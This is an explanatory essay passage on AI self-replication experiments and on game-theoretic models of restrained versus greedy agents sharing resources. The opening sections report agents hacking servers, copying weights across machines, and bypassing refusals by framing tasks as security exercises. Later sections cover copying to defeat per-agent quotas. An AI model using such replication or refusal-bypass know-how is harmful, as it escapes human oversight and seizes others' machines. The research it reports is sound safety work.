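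In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute split self-replication into parts with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. These covered obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts and were improving fast. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups. RepliBench scored each part separately, so a model that could do every part might still have failed to do them in sequence.

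A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a model on it, and counted a run as successful if the installed model answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

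| Model doing the copying | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

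Air and colleagues emphasize the first column of results, which is the right one for measuring capability. The second column is more relevant to population growth, because an agent that refuses leaves no copies in that attempt. Refusal is a trained-in restraint, and it cut GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half. It was also unreliable. Qwen models often refused when the task looked like unauthorized access, but describing it as a security exercise could get around that.

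A population grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. That takes about four attempts per copy at Qwen3.6-27B's overall success rate of 27%, and about fourteen at Qwen3.5's 7%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that there is always another equally weak server to try.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction, and it spread to the United States, Finland, and then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. They ended the run after the third step. In a larger, separate set of trials with Qwen3.5, the success rate among runs without refusals fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

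The weights were the same at every step and the target servers differed, so the falling rates need not mean that the copies got worse. The agents gained full control of the server in 94% of runs at the second step, compared with 64% at the first. Most failures at the second step came afterwards, while the agents were moving the weights and getting the new copy to run. If copies do not degrade, a chain could in principle continue for as long as each copy finds a suitable machine.

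Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another every hour, a single one would fill 20,000 hosts in about 15 hours, so at that rate the supply of hosts would matter much more than speed. Air and colleagues also expect finding suitable servers to be the main bottleneck. Qwen3.5's weights take up 119 gigabytes, and even the smaller models needed a server with a powerful graphics processor. Few such servers are open to the internet, and the experiment gave each agent the address of its target, so the agents didn't have to find one. The targets also had a single easy weakness and no defenses, so the success rates are probably much higher than they would be against a company's real machines.

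### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

A model that could run on household gadgets would have many more hosts. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that this may be only months away. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the boxes cost about $55 each and that none had enough memory to hold the model alone.

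The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 43 minutes per 1,000 tokens. This slow speed helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double only every few days, while Mirai doubled in little over an hour. They argue that the AI version would still be hard to stop, since it has no central point to shut off and could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. In one of their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

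Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai with downloadable weights, reached all eight in four of five trials. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, it reached seven in the other trial, and the model it spread was a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

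Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In the growth equations, r would then rise over time even though the weights stayed the same, so a program that started slowly could overtake a rival that learned nothing. Selection between lineages can also act on the notes as well as the weights.

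量子位 also gives a figure for K. Kimwolf, a network made up mostly of hijacked TV boxes and cheap routers, had over 2 million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, that is room for about 133,000 copies. If the two programs from the worked example competed for that space, with the same doubling times of 6 and 3 days, the restrained program would end up with about 32,000 copies against 101,000, despite its hundredfold head start. It would have needed to start with about 258 copies to keep half the space. But a system that runs only where the owner allows it would not be on those devices, so an unrestrained replicator would not have to compete with it there. Instead, people would limit the replicator's growth by securing or unplugging the devices.

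### The critics' objections

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, denied that the experiments showed self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes him as complaining that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, had a milder response and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

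Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices had no login. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also describes simplified tests with some security measures removed.

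The strongest objection to the test is that the directing model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It was therefore installing another model rather than copying itself, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread. So the test did not demonstrate a replicator without a central off switch, which is the feature that makes the warning serious. The TV boxes showed that a fairly capable model can run without such a server, but people had set it up on them. Nobody has yet combined the two results. Palisade's chain is better evidence of self-replication because the model copied its own weights, though it needed far more expensive machines.

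A program spreads at the same rate whether it started copying on its own initiative or because a person told it to, so the complaint that the agents had orders to spread bears mainly on who is likely to start one. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests even as success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading by itself. A criminal would tell a model to spread, which models seem not to attempt on their own, and would have little reason to choose one that refuses or stops at a fixed number of copies.

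## Why an unrestrained minority can gain on a restrained majority

In the growth equations for replicators, competition between programs does not change the number of hosts. With a renewable stock, however, an agent that takes more than its rivals can end up with a larger share of a much smaller harvest.

### Five agents sharing one pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a pool of 100 units for 12 months. Each month the agents take what they want, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 100. If the pool falls below 5 units, it never recovers.

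If each agent takes 10 units a month, they take 50 between them, the remaining 50 double, and the pool is full again. After 12 months each agent has 120 units.

Now suppose one agent takes 30 units a month while the other four keep taking 10. Together they take 70 in the first month, and the remaining 30 double to 60. In the second month they try to take 70 again, but only 60 are available. If each agent receives units in proportion to its request, the greedy agent gets 25.7 and the others get 8.6 each, which empties the pool. The greedy agent ends with about 56 units and the others with about 19 each.

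The greedy agent has three times as much as any rival and 43% of the whole harvest instead of 20%. But it has less than half of the 120 units it would have had if it had taken 10 a month. GovSim itself hands out scarce units at random, which would leave the greedy agent with about 50 and each of the others with about 20.

A little overharvesting is enough to ruin this pool. If one agent takes 11 units a month instead of 10, the pool starts the next five months at 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 units, and runs out in the sixth month. The shortfall more than doubles each month because missing units can't reproduce. The agent that took an extra unit each month ends with about 63 units, and the others end with about 57 each.

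If the others take 10 a month whatever happens, an agent that cares only about its own total does best by taking 10 a month for eleven months and all of the remaining 60 in the last, for a total of 170. That plan works only if the agent knows when the contest ends, and it leaves the agent just 1.4 times as far along as its rivals. Taking 30 from the start makes more sense for an agent that wants to be as far ahead as possible, or one that expects the pool to run out soon anyway.

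### What the other four can do about it

The four restrained agents could compensate for the greedy one by cutting back to 5 units each from the first month. The five agents would then take 50 in total again, and the pool would last. The four could also exclude the greedy agent and divide the 50 units among themselves, getting 12.5 each a month.

| | Greedy agent's total | Each other agent's total | Whole harvest |
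|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| One takes 30, four take 10 | 56 | 19 | 130 |
| One takes 30, four take 5 | 360 | 60 | 600 |
| Four exclude it and take 12.5 | 0 | 150 | 600 |

By cutting back, the four roughly triple what they would have had from a collapsed pool, but each now has only a sixth as much as the greedy agent, down from a third. Cutting back is the right choice for agents that need the units for their work, but it is the worst choice if somebody will compare them with the greedy agent and keep the winner.

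The four also have to give way immediately. If they notice the problem only after the first month, the pool is already down to 60. The greedy agent then takes another 30 and the remaining 30 double to 60, so the pool holds steady only if the four take nothing. If they take 5 each, only 10 units are left to double, so the pool drops to 20 and runs out the month after.

Excluding the greedy agent still works after a month's delay. The other four agents take 2.5 units each in the second month, leaving 50 to double, and then 12.5 each in every later month. They finish with 137.5 each, more than if the greedy agent had been restrained from the start. They would also gain by excluding a restrained agent, so exclusion does not by itself favour restraint. Exclusion is one of several protections, along with grouping, reciprocity and other sanctions, and the basic pool includes none of them.

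### Why the unrestrained share keeps rising

To add selection to the five-agent example, suppose that an operator runs a fixed number of agents and each month reassigns their slots in proportion to what each type harvested. An unrestrained agent still takes three times as much as a restrained one, so the ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents triples every month. Starting from one agent in five, the unrestrained share rises to 43% after one month, 69% after two and 87% after three. Even if only one agent in a thousand were unrestrained at the start, unrestrained agents would be in the majority after seven months, provided the pool lasted. Biologists call this kind of spread from rarity an invasion.

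The replicator equation describes the same process in continuous time. If x is the unrestrained share of the population, f_U is the fitness of unrestrained agents and f̄ is the average fitness of all agents, then

dx/dt = x(f_U − f̄)

A type gains share whenever it does better than average. With only two types, and f_R for the fitness of restrained agents, the average is x·f_U + (1 − x)·f_R, and the equation becomes

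dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_U − f_R)

The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either type is rare and fastest when the two are equally common. Only the difference in fitness determines which type gains.

*An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how to put a game's payoffs into this equation by weighting each one by the chance of meeting that kind of opponent. In Ostrom's two-herder game, a herder who grazes freely earns 1 more than one who holds back, whatever the mix of herders, so free grazing always spreads. As the share of free grazers, x, rises from 0 to 1, the average profit, 10(1 − x), falls from 10 to 0.

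A shared stock leads to the same result by a different route. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model consumers that harvest one resource at different intensities. In the simplest version, a consumer with intensity s takes s·n from a stock of size n, turns each unit into c offspring, and dies at a rate m that is the same for every type. Its fitness is csn − m, so

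f_U − f_R = c(s_U − s_R)n

This is above zero whenever the unrestrained type takes more and some of the resource remains. Overharvesting reduces n for both types, and the restrained type gains no advantage from having caused less of the damage. A low stock therefore slows the unrestrained type's advance but never reverses it.

### From a falling stock to extinction

How far the stock falls depends on how fast it regrows. Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource*, pair the replicator equation with an equation for the stock. With n as a fraction of the maximum, r as the regrowth rate, and e_R and e_U as the harvest rates of restrained and unrestrained agents, it reads

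dn/dt = rn(1 − n) − n[(1 − x)e_R + x·e_U]

If the growth rate r is lower than both harvest rates, the stock vanishes even when everyone is restrained. If r is higher than both, the stock shrinks but survives. For example, with r = 1, the stock stays at 50% of its maximum if all agents are restrained and harvest at a rate of 0.5, and at 20% if all are unrestrained and harvest at 0.8.

When r lies between the two rates, whether the stock survives depends on the share of unrestrained agents. Unrestrained agents that harvest at 1.2 would destroy this stock if they were alone. The stock can still settle at 15% when half of the agents are unrestrained, but it has no sustainable level once they pass 71%. A growing minority can therefore look harmless for some time. In the bare pool, payoffs do not respond to the state of the resource. Bairagya and colleagues also let payoffs vary with that state,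 and in some versions of their model holding back becomes the better choice when the stock is low.

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) calls the loss of the whole resource a collapsing tragedy and a partial loss a component tragedy. Trees competing for light are an example of a component tragedy. A taller tree shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, but the forest receives no more light and puts a lot of growth into trunks. The agents that flooded a job queue wasted effort in much the same way.

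Cells of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperate to build a structure that releases spores. Rankin and colleagues describe cheaters that skip the building work and produce more spores than the others. These cheaters can take over a population and drive it extinct. Such extinctions are hard to find in nature because the evidence disappears with the population, so most of the commons that biologists can study are ones where something prevented a collapse.

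Evolutionary suicide is a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001, *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*). Each adaptation spreads because it benefits the individuals that adopt it, but together the adaptations make the environment uninhabitable.

In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, the resource dies out by itself if it falls below an eighth of its full size, much as GovSim's pool fails below 5 units. The model starts with consumers that harvest lightly and also compete with each other directly, and harder harvesting always spreads among them. As harvesting intensity rises from 3 to just under 4.28, the level at which the stock settles falls from about 67% of its full size to about 29%. Above 4.28, the stock cannot settle at any level, and both the resource and its consumers die out.

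This kind of extinction has to be sudden. If the population shrank gradually to nothing as harvesting intensified, the hardest harvesters could barely survive even with the resource almost to themselves. Slightly more moderate agents would then outcompete them, and selection would move the population away from extinction. This extinction can therefore happen only if the harder harvesters are still doing well just before it.

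### When taking more is a losing strategy

All of this assumes that an agent can take more without needing more to keep going. That may not hold if, for instance, it takes more by running a larger model or making more searches. The ecologist David Tilman built a theory of competition around R* (pronounced "R star"), the lowest level of a resource on which a species can maintain itself. The resulting rule is that if one resource limits every type, the type with the lowest R* excludes the others (the usual reference is Tilman 1982, *Resource Competition and Community Structure*).

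A type grows at a rate equal to its intake times the stock, minus its upkeep. Growth is zero when the stock equals upkeep divided by intake, and that ratio is R*. Compare a restrained type with two versions of an unrestrained type that takes twice as much:

| | Intake | Upkeep | R* | Growth rate at a stock of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unrestrained, low upkeep | 2 | 0.15 | 0.075 | +0.05 |
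| Unrestrained, high upkeep | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.05 |

Restrained agents on their own multiply until they have reduced the stock to 0.10, where they only just replace their losses. A few unrestrained newcomers with an upkeep of 0.15 can still grow at that level. They reduce the stock to 0.075, and the restrained agents die out. Unrestrained newcomers with an upkeep of 0.25 shrink at 0.10 and never get established. Because the unrestrained type takes twice as much, it wins only if its upkeep is less than twice the restrained type's, or below 0.20 here.

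The two types tie at exactly 0.20. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* cites a classic experiment by Hansen and Hubbell in which two bacteria with similar R* values coexisted.

The same rule applied to the replicators that competed for free hosts. The program that could keep going with fewer free hosts won.

When the restrained type wins under this rule, it wins because it needs little, not because it leaves more for others. It drives the stock down to 0.10, below the 0.125 its high-upkeep rival would have left. An agent that could live on 0.10 but kept the stock at 0.20 to leave more for others would let both unrestrained types move in.

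Early results can also mislead. With a full stock of 1, the high-upkeep type grows at a rate of 1.75 and the restrained type at 0.90. The high-upkeep type gains share until the stock falls below 0.15, when the restrained type starts to catch up. If something regularly refills the stock before then, the restrained type may never start to catch up.

Ecologists have tested the rule fairly thoroughly. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about 75% of the tests in one meta-analysis supported the theory's predictions, and 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies supported it strongly. Ecologists know much less about natural communities in variable conditions, which are probably closer to the conditions agents face on a busy network.

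The rule also applies only when a single resource is limiting. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains that two types can coexist on two resources if each has the lowest R* for a different one. An agent that needs little memory might therefore survive alongside one that needs little bandwidth.

Evolutionary suicide can occur even when the R* rule decides which type wins. Parvinen and Dieckmann ran their model again without direct competition between consumers, so that the type with the lowest R* always won. More intense harvesting still spread, and the stock began to swing. The population survived these swings at a harvesting intensity of 0.2234 but went extinct at 0.2240. The winning type's R* was then about half of the full stock, but the swings carried the stock below the level from which it could recover. *The HKV method of solving of replicator equations*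 (2012) describes the same sequence in another model, from steady coexistence through oscillation to extinction as consumption rises.

Growing swings are the warning sign in such a system, so anyone watching only for a steady decline would miss the danger. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that the simplest natural safeguard is the upkeep that harvesting requires. If upkeep rises steeply enough with intensity, harvesting harder stops bringing a net gain before the stock reaches the point of collapse.

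## Conditions under which restraint survives competition

The restrained agents in the five-agent pool were worse off for holding back, and the greedy one got part of the benefit. *Evolution of Restraint* classifies this restraint as a form of altruism. Altruism still persists in nature through mechanisms that either send the benefits of restraint mainly to other restrained agents or impose a loss on agents that take more.

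### Groups with different mixes of agents

Assortment means that restrained agents interact mostly with other restrained agents, so they receive most of the benefit of one another's restraint. Suppose two machines host 100 agents each. On machine A, 90 agents are restrained and the shared resource is in good condition. Each round, the restrained agents there double in number, while the unrestrained ones multiply by 2.4. On machine B, only 10 agents are restrained and the resource is in poor condition. The number of restrained agents there stays the same each round, while the number of unrestrained ones grows by 20%.

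| | Restrained | Unrestrained | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, before | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Machine A, after | 180 | 24 | 88% |
| Machine B, before | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Machine B, after | 10 | 108 | 8% |
| Both, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both, after | 190 | 132 | 59% |

Unrestrained agents multiply 20% faster on both machines, so the restrained share of each machine's population falls. The restrained share of the combined population still rises, because most restrained agents are on machine A, whose population grows by 104%, while machine B's grows by 18%.

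The Price equation, named after George Price, separates these two effects. *The Price Equation Program* gives this form for groups:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w · Δp)

Here p is the restrained share in a group, Δp is the change in that share within the group, and w is the group's growth divided by the average growth of all groups. The covariance is positive when groups with a larger restrained share grow faster, and E averages over the groups. In the example, the difference in growth between the machines adds 10.7 percentage points to the restrained share and competition within them subtracts 1.7, for a net rise of 9 points.

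The groups have to differ a lot in their mix of agents for restraint to gain overall. If each machine had hosted 50 agents of each type, with multipliers halfway between those of A and B, the overall restrained share would have fallen to about 45%. If the multipliers rise linearly with a machine's restrained share, restraint gains only when the split is more uneven than about 73 to 27.

The gain is also temporary if agents never move between machines. With the same multipliers every round, the restrained share peaks at 74% after five rounds, is back at 50% after twelve and keeps falling, because unrestrained agents eventually take over machine A as well. Restraint lasts only if agents regularly form new groups that again differ from each other. Large groups drawn at random have similar shares of restrained agents, so the new groups usually have to be small. In an extreme case, *Strong segregation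 promotes self-destructive cooperation* finds that a self-sacrificing trait persisted only when the mean group size was below about 1.5.

For agents that meet in pairs, the condition is simple. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes a game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Ostrom's herders play exactly this game, since holding back costs a herder 1 and earns the other 11. Let r be how much likelier a restrained agent is than an unrestrained one to have a restrained partner. Restraint then brings in r · b more and costs c, so it spreads if

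r > c/b

For the herders, that means r must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If a herder lost 1 by holding back and the partner gained only 1.2, r would have to be above 83%.

The Price equation only describes how a population changes, so it cannot by itself show that restraint caused a group to grow. *Beyond formal equivalence* points out that selection on individuals can also produce differences between groups. If machine A's restrained majority grew only because the machine had faster processors, that growth would still appear in the equation as a between-group gain for restraint.

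Competition within a group disappears if its members are all alike. Gardner (2015) argues in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that groups will look designed for their own success only if there is little or no selection within them, as when their members are clones. A group of identical copies of one restrained program meets that condition until one copy changes or an outsider joins.

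### Local and global resources

Restrained agents can end up together when they spread slowly from place to place. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and co-workers tested this with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, in a large network of small populations. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when the two competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. The prudent viruses dominated when migration was only local, but rapacious ones evolved and took over when viruses could migrate anywhere.

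Kerr's group later looked for the genetic cause. In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) found that rapacious viruses enter and leave their hosts quickly, and that mutations at a single site in the genome were enough to produce the trade-off between competing well and being productive. Restraint that depends on one gene is easy to lose, as it would be in a program where it depended on one setting.

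*The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains why it matters how far a strain can spread. A virulent strain quickly uses up the hosts around it, until most infected hosts have only infected neighbours. If it cannot spread far, it has few new hosts to infect, while a milder strain still has healthy hosts nearby.

*Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* reports a test on *E. coli* with a protective capsule. The test compared two viruses grown separately and together, with nothing else changed. One was engineered to release an enzyme that helps viruses infect these bacteria. It multiplied more than the ordinary virus when they were grown separately, but did worse when they were grown together and the ordinary virus could use the enzyme without making it.

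These results do not carry over to every network. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* uses a disease model to show that selection favours more virulent strains when local populations differ in, for example, birth rates or how much their hosts move. An agent on the internet can also usually reach a distant machine as easily as a nearby one, which is closer to the condition in which rapacious viruses won.

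*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) compared local and global resources in a simulation. Restrained agents never harvested more than the maximum sustainable yield, while unrestrained ones took as much as they physically could. In the global version, all agents drew on a single stock. In the local version, each square of a grid had its own stock, and agents could share it with neighbours or keep them out.

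With a single stock, the resource and the population collapsed in every run, after 123 steps on average. With local stocks, 98% of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps, and restraint became the dominant strategy through selection between groups. According to the Price equation, this selection favoured restraint in 96% of time intervals during the first half of the local runs, while selection within groups favoured it in only 12%. With a single stock, both kinds of selection mostly worked against restraint.

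Restrained agents won in the local runs because unrestrained agents ruined their own surroundings and died. These deaths reduced the population's total mass to about 40% of its peak by step 100, and the restrained survivors spread only slowly into the emptied squares.

The agents also started in ten clusters, so restrained agents were somewhat grouped together from the beginning, and no agent could think ahead. Zandee and colleagues say that global resources need not collapse, and cite the protection of the ozone layer. Their result applies best to agents that keep harvesting the same way whatever happens to the stock.

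### Restraint that depends on the partner

An agent that keeps meeting the same partner can make its restraint conditional. It holds back in the first round, and after that only as long as its partner has held back too. If another round follows each one with probability w, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is two if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.9.

The payoffs for such repeated games, as *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives them, use the T, R and P of the prisoner's dilemma. Two conditional agents restrain themselves throughout, so each earns

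R/(1 − w)

An unrestrained agent that meets a conditional one gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

T + wP/(1 − w)

Conditional restraint holds its ground if it earns at least as much. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ T(1 − w) + wP, and solving for w gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For Ostrom's herders, the threshold is (11 − 10)/(11 − 0), or 1/11, so another round needs to be only about 9% likely. In terms of cost and benefit, the threshold is c/b, which r also had to exceed under assortment.

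In the two-processor cluster, whether an agent benefits from restraint depends on whether it values jobs or processor time. An incumbent that released one slot lost one job, and the newcomer gained six. If the agents swapped roles every time they met and returned each other's favours, an agent that valued jobs would gain by releasing a slot whenever the chance of another meeting was more than one-sixth. But an agent that valued processor time would give up about 18 minutes now for about 18 minutes later, so it would expect to lose if there was any chance of not meeting again.

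The threshold shows when established conditional restraint can resist newcomers, but becoming established is harder. A lone conditional herder among free grazers loses 1 to each partner in the first round and never recovers the loss. Conditional herders must make up more than 10% of the population to do better than free grazers if w is 0.5, but only about 1% if w is 0.9.

An agent does not need a long memory to sustain cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied "partner" strategies, which are never the first to defect and make full cooperation the opponent's best reply. They showed that if a partner strategy looks back a fixed number of rounds, full cooperation is still the best reply for an opponent that remembers more.

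Conditional restraint does badly, however, when success is measured against an opponent's score. A conditional herder scores −1 to a free grazer's 11, and it only draws with another conditional herder. An operator that pairs two agents and keeps the higher scorer would therefore never pick it over its rival. Conditional herders succeed in a population because they earn so much when paired with each other.

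Restraint also requires both sides to care about future rounds. If the agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, and so neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either. An impatient agent behaves much like one that expects few further rounds, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that preserving a resource becomes sustainable only when agents give future payoffs enough weight. Reid and colleagues describe a related tactic called last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest.

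In a pool with many users, the threat of retaliation is hard to direct at overharvesters alone. An agent that responds to overharvesting by taking more itself hurts every other user, including the restrained ones, who may then do the same. Reid and colleagues warn that this spiral speeds up depletion.

### Penalties and who pays for them

A penalty can be aimed at the offender alone. It deters an agent that weighs costs and benefits if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

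q · F > g

where q is the chance of catching the agent, F is the penalty and g is what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose an agent that may take 10 units a month takes 30 once, for a gain of 20. If monitors catch one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 80 units. Excluding the agent from the resource costs it 10 units for every month that remains, so exclusion is a sufficient deterrent only while more than eight months are left.

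An agent that cares about its lead over rivals takes a larger penalty to deter. If overharvesting gains the agent 20 units and leaves each rival 5 units worse off, its lead grows by 25, so an agent that cares only about its lead would need to expect a penalty of more than 25 to hold back. Agents are easier to deter on a shared machine than in most fisheries, because logs can bring the probability of detection, q, close to 1.

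Ostrom studied communities that had kept fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems going for generations. They generally had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules suited to local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, and sanctions that started small and grew with repeated offences. Users mostly had a say in the rules. The language models that govern a simulated fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also have a say in its rules.

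Ostrom argued that small first penalties can work, even though they look too weak by the formula, because most users were willing to comply as long as others did. In her account, a small fine reminded the offender of the rules and reassured everyone else that someone was watching. An agent that only compares gains with penalties would accept a small fine in exchange for a larger gain. Graduated sanctions therefore suit a population of conditionally restrained agents better than a population with many unrestrained agents.

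Enforcement also uses resources, which creates a second commons problem. Suppose ten agents share a resource, and monitoring it takes 2 units a month but prevents losses of 10 units, or 1 for each agent. An agent that monitors alone loses a net 1 unit a month, while the other nine gain 1 each. Restrained agents that leave monitoring to others then outgrow those that do it, until nobody monitors and unrestrained agents can return. If all ten agents contributed 0.2 units, each would be 0.8 better off, but somebody would have to make them contribute.

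Some of the communities Ostrom studied found practical ways to monitor resource use. In certain Spanish irrigation systems, guards kept part of the fines they collected. Where farmers took turns using the water, the next farmer was already waiting nearby and had good reason to notice if the current one ran over time, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. A job queue could work the same way if each agent could see when the job ahead of it was due to finish.

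Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that complex groups need enforcement because self-restraint alone is not enough. Self-restraint evolves only as far as relatedness allows, meaning how much more alike group members are than random members of the population. A small model shows how far that is. Each agent puts a share z of its effort into grabbing from its group and the rest into useful work. If Z is the group's average z, the group produces 1 − Z, and each agent gets z/Z times an equal share of that. With relatedness r, grabbing settles at

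Z = 1 − r

A group with a relatedness of 0.25 therefore wastes three quarters of its effort. At a relatedness of 0.9 it wastes only a tenth, so enforcement can save little. This fits Frank's (1996) result, which he called surprising, that policing spreads more readily when relatedness is low. Relatedness may well be low among agents from many developers.

Frank (2003) argues in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* that when agents have few ways to compete against their neighbours, they can do better only by making the whole group more productive. Policing therefore changes which behaviour selection favours, in addition to punishing offenders.

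In Zandee and colleagues' local runs, monitoring became dominant, and selection between groups favoured it in 94% of intervals during the first half. Agents that monitored in these runs could see how others harvested and exclude those that took too much. But the model's listed penalties cover fighting and moving, not monitoring, so it doesn't show that agents would keep enforcing limits if doing so put them at a disadvantage.

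### Quotas and fair schedulers

Whoever controls a shared machine can cap what agents take instead of punishing them afterwards. A quota limits an agent's total use, and a rate limit restricts its use per minute or hour. A fair scheduler divides capacity equally and gives any unused share to agents that can use more.

The details affect absolute and relative success differently. Suppose a machine has 60 slots. A restrained agent asks for only the 20 it needs, and an unrestrained agent asks for 100.

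| Rule | Restrained agent gets | Unrestrained agent gets | Idle slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Fair scheduler | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Quota of 30 each | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Dividing slots in proportion to requests rewards agents for asking for more than they need. Under the fair scheduler, the restrained agent gets everything it asked for, no matter how much its rival requests, and no slot sits idle. The restrained agent still ends up with half as many slots as its rival. A fixed quota narrows that gap but leaves ten slots idle.

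For agents that need to finish their jobs, the fair scheduler is the better rule. If an operator will keep whichever agent used more slots, the restrained agent loses under all three rules. It could match its rival only by claiming its full 30 slots, including 10 it does not need. Outside allocation prevents a rival from taking an agent's share, but the agent can still fall behind if it leaves part of that share unused.

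### Why copying defeats a quota per agent

If the unrestrained agent makes nine copies of itself, each of which asks the fair scheduler for 100 slots, eleven agents share the machine and each gets about 5.5. The restrained agent drops from 20 slots to 5.5, and its rival's ten instances hold about 54.5 between them, although no instance has taken more than its fair share.

When instances share a machine equally and all want more than they get, a program with k instances gets k/(k + 1) of the machine against a rival with one. A quota per agent fails in the same way, because a limit of 60 requests a minute becomes 600 for ten instances. Both rules reward programs for copying themselves. If an instance's share is enough to run another copy, the rule also supplies the resources for the growth that displaces other programs.

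Copies are cheap because developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues note. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many. According to Reid and colleagues, researchers studying Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, could establish only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, so dividing a resource equally among agents would have given some people far more than others.

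A quota therefore has to apply to something harder to copy than a program, such as a person, a company or a payment account. If each owner in the example gets an equal claim on the machine, the ten instances divide their owner's 40 slots among themselves and the restrained agent gets its 20 back. Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent to an accountable owner and issuing at most one root credential per person.

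Identity matters just as much for reciprocity and penalties. If an agent can return under a new name, its partners cannot make their restraint conditional on what it did before. Its loss from a ban is also at most the price of a new identity, so that price is an upper limit on F in the condition q · F > g. When new identities are free, F is zero and exclusion has no deterrent effect.

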